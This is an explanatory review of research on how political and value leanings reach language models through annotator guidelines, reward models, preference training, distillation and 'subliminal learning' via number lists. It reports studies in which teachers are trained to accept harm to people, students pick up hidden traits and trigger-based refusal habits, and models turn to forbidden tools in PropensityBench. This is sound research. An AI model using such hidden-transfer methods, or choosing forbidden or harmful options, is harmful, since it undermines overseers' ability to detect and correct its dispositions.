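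The contractors also had few chances to express political views directly. About 8.6% of the prompts in the SFT training data, or roughly 1,100, asked for opinionated content, and many of those were probably not about politics. Only 0.3% asked for a moral judgment. If the contractors gave InstructGPT its leaning, most of it must have come from answers about other subjects.

Bai and colleagues found that training on their crowdworkers' choices made the models more positive about all racial and religious groups. But the models' gender biases remained very strongly correlated with those of the language models they started from.

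### Reward models that favour the left

Reward models learn from preference labels, so a leaning in the labels should show up in the models' scores. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three openly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap was largest in the largest model.

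This fits the researchers' suspicion that human labels introduce the leaning. To see what happened without such subjective labels, they trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of the base model Pythia and four collections of facts, including school science questions and claims based on Wikipedia. They also removed the few examples with political content (about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher.

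Nobody had given these models a rule about respect or asked annotators which answer they preferred, so preference labels are not necessary for a left lean. The researchers checked whether wording could explain the lean, for example if false statements and right-leaning statements both contained "not" more often. A simple model based on short word sequences alone reproduced the lean for only one of the four collections, the one written by chat models.

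Fulay and colleagues used a regression to estimate how a statement's political side affects its score, both overall and by topic. Adding the two effects gives the differences below, where a negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order within a column are comparable.

| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on facts |
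|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Infrastructure | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The lean in the preference-trained models is much stronger on climate change and infrastructure than on topics such as immigration and LGBTQ+ rights, where it should be strongest if rules against demeaning people had produced it. The right-leaning result on taxes fits that explanation better, since such rules have little to do with tax rates. But the models trained on facts also lean right on taxes, even though their training didn't teach them to avoid demeaning people.

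The results can still support a version of the shared-guidelines explanation, because developers ask for truthfulness. A model rewarded for true statements may come to favour the side that its pretraining text associates with being right, perhaps because of subjects such as climate science. A reward model trained on something unrelated to truth, such as correct grammar, would help test this. If it also leaned left, the cause would more likely be Pythia's pretraining text than the reward for truth.

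All these results depend on statements that GPT-3.5 wrote. The researchers told it to keep each pair similar in style and length, and they checked its output. If GPT-3.5 leans left, it could still have made the left-leaning statements slightly more appealing, and any kind of reward model might respond to that.

### The same labels on different base models

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it may favour some values before it sees any preference labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, they had found that two reward models trained by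 one developer on the same preference data favoured different answers. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one based on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

The same contrast appeared across the ten models. Over 54 wordings of the questions, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. Among words linked to the five moral foundations, Llama-based models ranked those for authority and fairness higher on positive questions, while Gemma-based models ranked those for care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

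The researchers compared the language models themselves to find where the difference came from. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the word's score is ½(p + q)(log q − log p). A positive score means that Llama gives the word a higher probability than Gemma does. Multiplying by the average probability keeps words that neither model is likely to use from dominating. For example, a word with p = 0.1 and q = 0.6 scores 0.63. A word with p = 0.000000001 and q = 0.000001 scores almost zero, although Llama makes it a thousand times more likely. In a comparison of small instruction-tuned versions, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. The base versions also differed on the lists of achievement and relationship words, so the contrast began in pretraining.

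Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models, changing the starting model and keeping the labels and settings the same. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed at first, then stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Roughly 100,000 preference pairs from another collection removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma but did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preference pairs, though that group used a method designed to preserve some of the original model.

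This counts against the idea that a reward model simply records what annotators want. It fits better with the shared-guidelines explanation, because the same labels made different models more alike. Llama's reward model came to score "families" higher, and Gemma's came to score "choice" higher. If several developers' annotators made similar choices, their models could converge in the same way, given enough labels. However, the experiment measured one-word answers about love and freedom, which are not left–right issues.

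### Preference pairs that share a stance

A leaning in a reward model matters only if it reaches the chat model. To test whether it does, Bhatia and colleagues took the students they had fine-tuned on WildChat and Alpaca and trained them further on two popular preference datasets, each cut to 60,908 pairs. HH-RLHF contains the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers, and UltraFeedback contains ratings of answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The researchers used PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimization), a variant of DPO that does not compare the model with its earlier version.

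They describe the resulting changes in stance as minimal. That understates the results for UltraFeedback, where SimPO raised the share of supportive answers on climate action by 27 percentage points and PPO by 20. Most other changes were much smaller. The share of neutral answers fell by 5 to 24 points under all three methods on each of the three topics they report. Raters who value helpfulness may prefer an answer that engages with the question to one that avoids it, so the models may have learned directness from the labels more than a political position.

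The small changes have a simple explanation. When GPT-4o labelled the stances in both collections, the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs had nearly the same stance. They differed in length, tone or style. DPO trains the model to minimize

−log σ(β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))])

where A is the preferred answer, B is the rejected one, π and π₀ are the probabilities under the current model and the model before this stage, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The model therefore learns from whatever distinguishes A from B, and not from a stance they share.

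To check this, the researchers made pairs that differed in stance. They took 9,453 prompts from the two collections and had a Qwen model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one copy of each student with the supportive answers marked as preferred, and another with the labels reversed. For the Llama 3 3B student that had learned from WildChat, the share of answers taking the favoured stance changed by these percentage points:

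| Topic | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| | oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration | support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| | oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Climate action | support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| | oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

The prompts, answers and student stayed the same, so the difference between the two copies comes from the labels. Preference labels can therefore set a model's stance, at least with DPO. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the student already tends towards and moves it only partway towards others. The immigration results fit that conclusion, but on abortion the student went from almost always neutral to opposed at least 90% of the time.

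SimPO moved this student towards support but hardly ever towards opposition, as one would expect if its neutral answers hid a supportive leaning.

The comparison between methods is less reliable than the comparison between labels because the researchers used each method's recommended settings, which differed. DPO's learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. The student's stance also shifted more when the researchers reduced PPO's penalty for moving away from the earlier model. So although PPO had near-zero effects here, a company using it with other settings might still be able to change a model's politics.

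### Why example answers matter more

Annotators can pass on a political view when they write an answer from scratch, but not when they choose between two answers with the same stance. So the results weaken the case that preference labels caused the shared leaning, but leave open whether guidelines caused it through example answers. OpenAI's contractors wrote such answers for InstructGPT, and in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on example answers set most stances.

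This route cannot account for every developer's models. Bai and colleagues did no supervised training on human-written answers, so their assistant could have learned its norms from people only through preference labels or through what people had written on the web. Labels also had more opportunity to build up an effect, because the team retrained the models about once a week and collected new comparisons from the updated versions. If crowdworkers slightly favoured one stance, the next week's model could offer them answers a little further in that direction. A fixed dataset, like those in the later experiments, cannot reproduce this.

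Evidence from a much larger model also points to example answers. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been given only supervised fine-tuning with the finished products, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two versions behaved very similarly on moral dilemmas about AI conduct, on harmful requests, on harmless requests that only look harmful, and on tasks where the model could cheat.

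The researchers had not expected this, and they warn against assuming that it holds for other companies' models. They did not describe any political tests. Their most relevant result is that supervised fine-tuning seems to determine how often Gemini refuses harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses too many of these may also refuse ordinary political questions.

The Gemini results don't favour human guidelines over a teacher model as the explanation, because the researchers do not identify who or what wrote the example answers. The results do suggest that developers may find it hard to enforce a rule by deleting the examples that break it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, by the same Google DeepMind team, reports that filtering out examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. A model might therefore keep a political leaning even if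 its developer removed openly partisan answers from the training data.

### When the annotator is a chat model

The explanations become hard to separate once a chat model does the labelling. In UltraFeedback, a chat model supplied the ratings. If that model rates progressive answers as slightly more helpful or honest, its leaning can enter the student's training through the preference labels, even though it wrote none of the answers. The two answers in most UltraFeedback pairs share a stance, which limits this effect, but a developer could choose pairs whose answers differ more.

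The results for reward models may already include some of this influence. UltraRM, the largest of the three reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested, had the strongest left lean. It comes from the team that built UltraFeedback, so it probably learned some of its preferences from a chat model rather than from people.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a method in which a model judges answers by a short list of written principles. People still judged helpfulness for the models it started with, but a model judged harmlessness. Although the rules are explicit and no crowdworker interprets them, the judgments still depend on norms the judging model picked up from its own pretraining text and annotators. For example, a principle favouring the "less harmful" answer does not specify whether a defence of strict border control is harmful, so the model applies those norms to decide.

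A leaning in the student could then come from the wording of the principles or from the judge model that applied them. An experiment could measure each contribution separately by first replacing the judge with one of the opposite leaning, then restoring the original judge and rewriting the principles.

### The missing experiment

The same approach would work with people. A research group could recruit one set of annotators, give them the same prompts under different guidelines, and train copies of the same base model on the results. One guideline could stress kindness and avoiding harm, as OpenAI's did. Another could require the strongest case on each side of any disputed question, and a third could require only that answers be useful. Some annotators would write example answers and others would rank existing ones, so the group could compare the two methods.

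If the students' leanings followed the guidelines, that would directly support the shared-guidelines explanation. Repeating the experiment with liberal and conservative annotators would show how much the annotators' own views affect the students' leanings. If every student leaned the same way regardless of the guidelines and the annotators, pretraining text would be the more likely cause.

None of these studies ran this experiment. Christian and colleagues varied the base model but kept the same labels, and Bhatia and colleagues reversed the labels without using any guidelines. Grok's developer has different stated aims, but comparing Grok with other models can't replace the experiment because Grok also differs from them in many other ways. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that the effect of different instructions on a model's behaviour needed more study, and this is still true of the effect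 on political leanings.

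## Distillation from teachers given a known leaning

Two research groups have compared student models whose teachers had opposed leanings, with the students trained only on their teachers' answers to ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues studied political and social opinions, and Tang and Yen studied willingness to accept a risk of harm to people. Nobody has yet trained copies of one model under different annotator guidelines.

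### Teachers that side with one group

Liu and colleagues took survey questions from OpinionQA and compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. The groups are often closer than this suggests, because a group's most common answer may have only a narrow lead.

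The researchers had a chat model reword half of the questions, 25 times each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the reworded versions and varied the share of answers that came from each group. They kept the other half of the questions out of training to test whether a teacher had learned a general leaning or only a set of answers.

The training exaggerated the imbalance in the data. After SFT on a mixture with 60% Democratic answers, the model sided with Democrats on 72% of the training questions where it sided with either party. With 40% Democratic answers, the figure was 26%. These two models became one pair of teachers.

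Other pairs came from longer recipes that added DPO, GRPO or both after SFT. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to one question, and training reinforces those that score above the average of those answers. Combining five recipes with three divisions of the public gave 15 pairs of teachers.

Each teacher then answered questions from three ordinary collections. WinoGrande questions involve working out which of two things a sentence refers to, such as whether the laptop or the bag was too large. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K has school arithmetic problems with written solutions. The students were three small base models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 1.7B and OLMo 2 1B, and each learned from one teacher's answers to one collection.

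### How much reached the students

Liu and colleagues call n₁ / (n₁ + n₂) the agreement score and the difference between the two students' scores the preference gap.

Suppose the Democratic teacher's student gives the Democratic answer to 48 of 100 questions, the Republican answer to 40, and some other answer to 12. Its agreement score is 48/88, or 0.545. If the Republican teacher's student gives 45 Democratic and 43 Republican answers, it scores 45/88, or 0.511. The gap of 0.034, or 3.4 points, comes from three questions on which the two students took different sides.

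The real gaps were about this small. The table gives their averages, in points, with the gap between the teachers for comparison.

| Model | Questions used to train the teachers | Questions kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

On the questions kept out of training, the students' gaps were between 3% and 13% of their teachers'. Liu and colleagues report a positive average gap for every recipe, division of the public, student and question collection. These four breakdowns group the same results in different ways, so they are not independent evidence, and an average can be positive even if some pairs of students had gaps in the opposite direction.

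Chance could also produce gaps of this size in a single pair. When the researchers repeated the opinion training of larger models with different random seeds, agreement scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points. Averaging over many pairs removes much of this noise, so the results for Llama and OLMo are probably real. The Qwen result is less certain because its gap is about one question in a hundred.

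A teacher's score poorly predicted how much its students would pick up. The researchers chose teachers with nearly the same scores from all five recipes, yet teachers trained with SFT and then GRPO passed on the most, and those trained with SFT and then DPO the least. The religion teachers also passed on more than the education teachers, although the education teachers' scores were further apart. Among the students, Llama 3.2 shares a model family and developer with the teachers, but its gap was no larger than OLMo's.

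### Opinions or option numbers?

The students seem to have learned, at least in part, which answer number to choose rather than which opinion to express. When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order, the apparent leaning of the models they had trained on opinions also reversed in most cases. A model that had learned the Democratic answer would still have chosen it after its number changed.

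That habit showed up in the teachers' ordinary answers too. The correct answer was "1" on 51% of the WinoGrande questions, but individual teachers answered "1" on anywhere from 13% to 95% of them. The teachers trained to side with evangelicals chose "1" less often than their counterparts under all five recipes. The evangelical answer had the higher number on 67% of the religion questions used in training, so a student that learned only to avoid "1" would look more evangelical.

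This can't be the whole explanation. The teachers chose the lettered options in MMLU with similar frequency, GSM8K has no options, and the average gap was positive for both. The researchers also reversed the options for three ordinary instruction-tuned models, whose answers often changed too. They report no such test for the distilled students. Such a test would show whether the students share their teachers' views or only their preference for certain option numbers.

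Another problem is that the students started as base models. Before any tuning, the three larger base models in the study chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the survey questions, so the researchers did not treat base models' answers as preferences. After training on only arithmetic, the students might still choose the first option most of the time, and a small gap between them could come from a slight difference in how often they did so. Without a usable score from before distillation, the experiment also can't show convergence, only that the two students ended up different.

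Finally, the researchers did not remove the teachers' wrong answers. The teachers got only 54% of the WinoGrande questions right, barely better than guessing, and 41% of the arithmetic questions. Teachers that make different mistakes produce different training data for their students, regardless of political leaning.

### Teachers that accept or avoid harm

Tang and Yen's students learned only from correct answers, so their teachers' mistakes can't explain the results. The researchers started from two chat models, Qwen 3 32B and Mistral Small 24B, and trained each on 22 unfinished sentences that had two possible endings. One begins, "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding teacher learned to say it would hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to say that two percent was low enough to proceed. During training, the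 researchers pushed the model's internal activity towards the unwanted ending while rewarding the intended one, which makes the training harder to undo.

An earlier pilot had shown that such training can mislead. Its teacher learned to agree or disagree with short statements about personality, but a control model trained in the same format on unrelated statements showed a shift towards accepting harm 68% as large as the teacher's when it answered directly. For the final version, the researchers therefore trained another control on endings about topics such as metres and feet, and its readiness to accept harm did not change significantly.

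They measured that readiness with a test from *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) that puts a model in charge of an operation and offers it two options. One option achieves the goal but risks harming people, and the other is safe but performs worse. In one scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The scenarios also pressure the model, for example by mentioning that competitors have already chosen the harmful option.

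Harm avoidance is the percentage of these scenarios in which the model chooses the safe option. A model could score well just by refusing every risk, so a second set of scenarios puts only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture at risk. Control pragmatism is the percentage of this second set in which the model accepts the damage and achieves the goal. Simhi and colleagues tested leading models in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harm to people 96% of the time but accepted damage to objects only 13% of the time, while GPT-4o scored 44% and 97% respectively.

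Tang and Yen's teachers answered science and reasoning questions, 6,943 of which went into the Qwen teachers' training sets. The students, Qwen 2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and Granite 4.1 8B, were already instruction-tuned. The table gives harm avoidance in percent.

| Model | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3 32B teachers' own scores** | | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
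| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| **Mistral Small teachers' own scores** | | 21.2 | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 |

With the Qwen teachers, students of all three models ranked in the same order as their teachers. The gap between the students of the two altered teachers was 27.7 points for Qwen 2.5, 23.5 for Granite and 15.2 for Ministral. Chance somewhat inflated the two largest gaps. Two more runs with different random seeds gave 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen 2.5, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The averages over all three runs, about 23 and 20 points, are better estimates, and they are still large compared with the 31-point gap between the teachers.

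The students learned about the same amount of science. Qwen 2.5 answered 37% of new science questions correctly before distillation, 58% after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 56% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. General caution explains part, but not all, of the students' difference in harm avoidance. In scenarios that threatened only objects, the harm-accepting teacher's student accepted the damage 95% of the time and the other student 85%, a much smaller gap than the one for harm to people.

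The table also shows why convergence is a poor measure of transfer. Ministral became more careful after learning from the harm-accepting Qwen teacher, rising from 14.0% to 18.9%, because even that teacher was more careful than Ministral was before training. A researcher who looked only at this student might conclude that the harm-accepting teacher had made it safer. Only a comparison with the other teachers' students shows that Ministral's increase was smaller than it would have been with a different teacher.

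### Where transfer was weak or absent

The Mistral teachers were almost as far apart as the Qwen teachers, at 27 points, but passed on much less of that difference. The resulting gap was 13.6 points in Qwen 2.5, 6.0 in Ministral and 0.3 in Granite. Tang and Yen did not find out why. A shared family doesn't seem to help the leaning transfer here either, since Ministral comes from the same company as the Mistral teachers but had a smaller gap than Qwen 2.5.

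The students' results followed no consistent order on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. The teachers hardly differed on these tests, so the results don't show whether refusals transfer. The harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 5.5% of the HarmBench requests and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0%. The teachers' training had changed how they weighed goals against risks but had little effect on which requests they refused.

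Other work suggests that some habits get lost in distillation. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) gave teachers a hidden habit of refusing when a certain trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' written answers picked up little of it, while those trained on the teachers' output probabilities sometimes picked up substantially more. A general leaning may therefore pass through ordinary answers more easily than an unusual stance on one issue. If so, a student of DeepSeek trained on arithmetic might take on some of its overall outlook but not its defence of the Chinese government.

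The leaning did pass on when the teacher wrote nothing. In another of Tang and Yen's experiments, the students, Qwen 2.5 and Granite, answered the questions themselves, and a Qwen 3 teacher only supplied the probability that it would have written the same text. Training moved the students towards text that the teacher gave a high probability. Over three runs, the students of the two altered teachers differed by an average of 7 points for Qwen 2.5 and 9 for Granite.

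### Does later training remove the leaning?

Developers usually train a student further after distillation, which could remove any leaning it picked up. Liu and colleagues tested how hard it is to remove a political leaning from models they had trained directly on opinions. They took 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from one that never sided with Democrats to one that did so 99% of the time, and retrained each on new mixtures of the two parties' answers.

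A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought all 11 versions close to an even split, but DPO on a balanced mixture left their leanings nearly unchanged. The fully Republican version stayed Republican until 70% of the preferred answers were Democratic, which brought it to the middle.

GRPO could not move that version to the middle even when every rewarded answer was Democratic, because GRPO relies on differences between the scores of the eight answers the model writes to each question. If all eight are Republican, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing. The fully Democratic version was easier to move and reached the middle once at least 80% of the rewarded answers were Republican.

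Even a successful reversal may be shallow. The researchers took models that had leaned Republican after the first stage of training and Democratic after the second, then halved the changes made in the second stage. On average, 59% of the answers that had matched the Democratic majority switched to the Republican one. Models that had leaned Republican after both stages kept all of their answers that had matched the Republican majority.

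Tang and Yen tried to remove leanings that students had picked up through distillation. They compared students of the harm-accepting Qwen teacher with students of the unaltered one, before and after DPO on 5,000 general safety preferences. DPO made all of them more careful. The gap between the two students shrank only from 14.6 to 12.8 points in Qwen 2.5, but fell from 16.6 to 7.0 in Granite. Preference pairs written to teach this trade-off did no better at closing the gap.

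SFT on safe answers to the same prompts nearly closed the gap, but mainly because all four students now accepted almost any harm. Their harm avoidance fell to between 3% and 8%, and their science results got worse.

In both studies, SFT overwrote an earlier difference, while DPO preserved much of it. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that SFT sets most stances and standard preference data change them little. But the comparison isn't fair to DPO, because Liu and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO, and Tang and Yen used one 20 times as high. DPO might have removed more of the difference at a higher learning rate.

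### From built teachers to ordinary ones

An obvious objection to both experiments is that the researchers gave the teachers their leanings on purpose. The objection is weaker for Liu and colleagues' teachers, which were about as one-sided as ordinary chat models on questions kept out of training. On those questions, the teachers in a pair were 29 points apart, or about 15 points each from an even split if they were equally far from it. The researchers also tested three ordinary instruction-tuned models on the same questions, and these were 14 points from an even split on average.

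If the effect is proportional, replacing a neutral teacher with an ordinary one that leans by 15 points should shift a student by roughly half the gap in the table, or between 0.5 and 2 points. The ordinary models lean by 14 points, so on these figures, answers to exam questions and arithmetic problems could account for only a small part of a chat model's political leaning.

Tang and Yen's results suggest a much larger effect, since some of their students picked up most of the difference between their teachers. One likely reason is that their teachers wrote more text. Their answers included their reasoning and averaged about 540 tokens, while Liu and colleagues' teachers answered WinoGrande and MMLU questions with a single number or letter. The students also differed in size and in whether they could already hold a conversation. The leanings differed too. Accepting a small risk to meet a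 target is a way of reasoning about a decision, so a worked solution may convey more of it than of someone's views on immigration.

Among the unaltered teachers in the same experiment, Qwen 3 avoided harm 13.7 points more often than Mistral Small. Its students also avoided harm more often than Mistral Small's, by 18.9 points for Qwen 2.5 and 13.7 points for both Ministral and Granite. This is what one would expect if ordinary teachers pass on their dispositions, but the two teachers also differ in writing style, skill and much else, so the comparison can't isolate disposition as the cause.

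The students in both experiments were small, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and changes in wording or answer order easily alter small models' answers. A stronger student might separate the content of an answer from the teacher's habits, or it might pick up those habits more accurately.

Both main tests also force a choice between fixed options, and models often behave differently when they can answer freely. ManagerBench does let the model reason before it chooses. Tang and Yen counted any answer that did not clearly choose one option as a failure to avoid harm, so a student that had learned to avoid taking sides would appear less inclined to avoid harm.

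The one less restrictive test used was PropensityBench, in which a model works on a task with software tools while its permitted tool keeps failing. The test measures whether the model turns to a forbidden tool whose name and description make the harm plain. In scenarios where they used any tool, Qwen 2.5 students of the harm-accepting teacher chose the forbidden one 31% of the time, versus 26% for students of the harm-avoiding teacher. For Granite students, the figures were 75% and 68%. These differences are in the same direction as on ManagerBench but much smaller, and the Granite difference nearly disappears in most versions of the test if unfinished tasks count as failures.

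No comparable test exists for politics. Liu and colleagues had their students choose from survey options, but didn't ask them to explain a tax policy or advise a voter. The students' training also contained no political questions, whereas the conversations that developers collect from chat models contain some. A teacher that answers such questions can influence its student's politics much more directly than one that only does arithmetic.

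Developers also rarely rely on one teacher. When Tang and Yen replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unaltered teacher's, Qwen 2.5 avoided harm about as often as if it had learned from the unaltered teacher alone. For Granite, they had to replace three-quarters of the answers. Mixing teachers can therefore dilute a leaning if the teachers disagree, but combining answers from several chat models that all lean left would do little to dilute that leaning.

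## How a leaning passes through data that never mention it

In Tang and Yen's experiment, some students became more willing to risk harming people and others less willing, after training only on correct answers to science and reasoning questions. Alex Cloud and colleagues had already reported a stranger case in 2025, with lists of numbers as the training data. They called it subliminal learning, when a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait.

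### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, the teacher, a standing instruction to love owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy, the student, on those lists without the instruction. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Preferences also passed through computer code, and a teacher that gave harmful answers passed on that tendency through numbers.

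In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raises the possibility that the researchers missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud answers that even the model that wrote the numbers can't tell better than chance which ones go with which trait. That makes an obvious code unlikely, but a model may respond to a pattern it can't identify when asked.

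### The pull of shared starting weights

The theoretical explanation starts with a teacher and student that have the same weights, θ₀, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training on owls moves the teacher's weights to θ₀ + Δ, and the student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on number prompts. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. So the step brings the student closer to the teacher, unless the teacher's change doesn't affect the number outputs, in which case the student doesn't move.

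A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows why training on numbers can pass on a preference. The model's fondness for owls is 2a + b, its output on a number prompt is a + b, and both weights start at 0. Training on owls moves the teacher to a = 2 and b = 1, so its fondness rises to 5 and its number output to 3. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and is trained to match the teacher's number output of 3. Because that output depends equally on both weights, training raises each to 1.5, and the student's fondness for owls rises to 4.5.

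A second student, with a different base model, also has a number output of a + b, but its fondness for owls is a − 2b. It too reaches 3 by raising both weights to 1.5, but its fondness falls to −1.5. In the first student, the link from owls to numbers also runs from numbers back to owls, but in the second the two links are unrelated, so training on the numbers could raise or lower the preference. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, prove a general version of this for models with many outputs, assuming for simplicity that teacher and student each take a single training step.

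Real training takes thousands of steps, but *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) cautions that the original proof's guarantee covers only the first step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens after that in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and a student with the same starting weights learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

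The pull towards reading digits was very weak, but it occurred on 78% of the training steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that pull from each step, the student copied the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. A pull too small to notice on any one step can therefore add up to a large change.

### Different base models

Cloud said in IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that the effect occurred only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Later work has found exceptions, most of them weak. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small base models on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, and control students on lists from teachers without one. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control, and the median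 rise in the animal's probability among those students. "Initial weights" means the random weights a model had before pretraining.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
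| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared weights are therefore not necessary, but little of the leaning transfers without them. Even these medians overstate the transfer between different models, because they exclude the students that did not beat every control, which were the large majority. Some of the strongest Pythia results also came from students trained for so long that their ability to write was damaged.

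The same researchers got a different result when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Pairs with the same base model no longer had a consistent advantage, and a fondness for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Although the text never mentioned bears, the preference was visible in the teacher's probabilities, which placed bear-related words among the ten most likely next words over a hundred times as often as the unaltered model's did. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation, almost nothing passed from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one.

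A company that makes a small version of its own large model can train it on the large model's probabilities, so this route could help explain a leaning that the company's models share. Developers who collect answers from a rival's chat model usually get only the text.

### What the student copies

The argument about weights doesn't cover a teacher that is only instructed to love owls, because an instruction doesn't change its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* by looking at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged a model's activations with and without the instruction and took the difference. This gave them a steering vector, a single direction that can be added to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. Adding the same vector everywhere works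 much like a small change to the weights.

Blank and colleagues added this vector to a model that had no instruction, and students trained on the numbers it wrote picked up the preference. Removing the vector from a teacher that did have the instruction eliminated nearly all of the effect. The students had learned a closely matching vector, and undoing their change along it removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

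In this account, the vector changes how the model talks about animals and, as a side effect, alters the numbers it produces in meaningless ways. A student that learns to reproduce these side effects acquires the vector, and with it the preference. The side effects differ between models, which would explain why preferences transfer poorly from one model to another. The account also predicts which preferences will not transfer. Of 16 animals tested, four had vectors that never made the model name the animal, and students did not learn those four preferences from numbers either.

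Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningless. A cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. If such associations carried the preference, random noise in the weights should obscure them. Hadley and Gultepe added the same noise to teacher and student, but transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. The link therefore seems to depend largely on accidental features of a model's weights.

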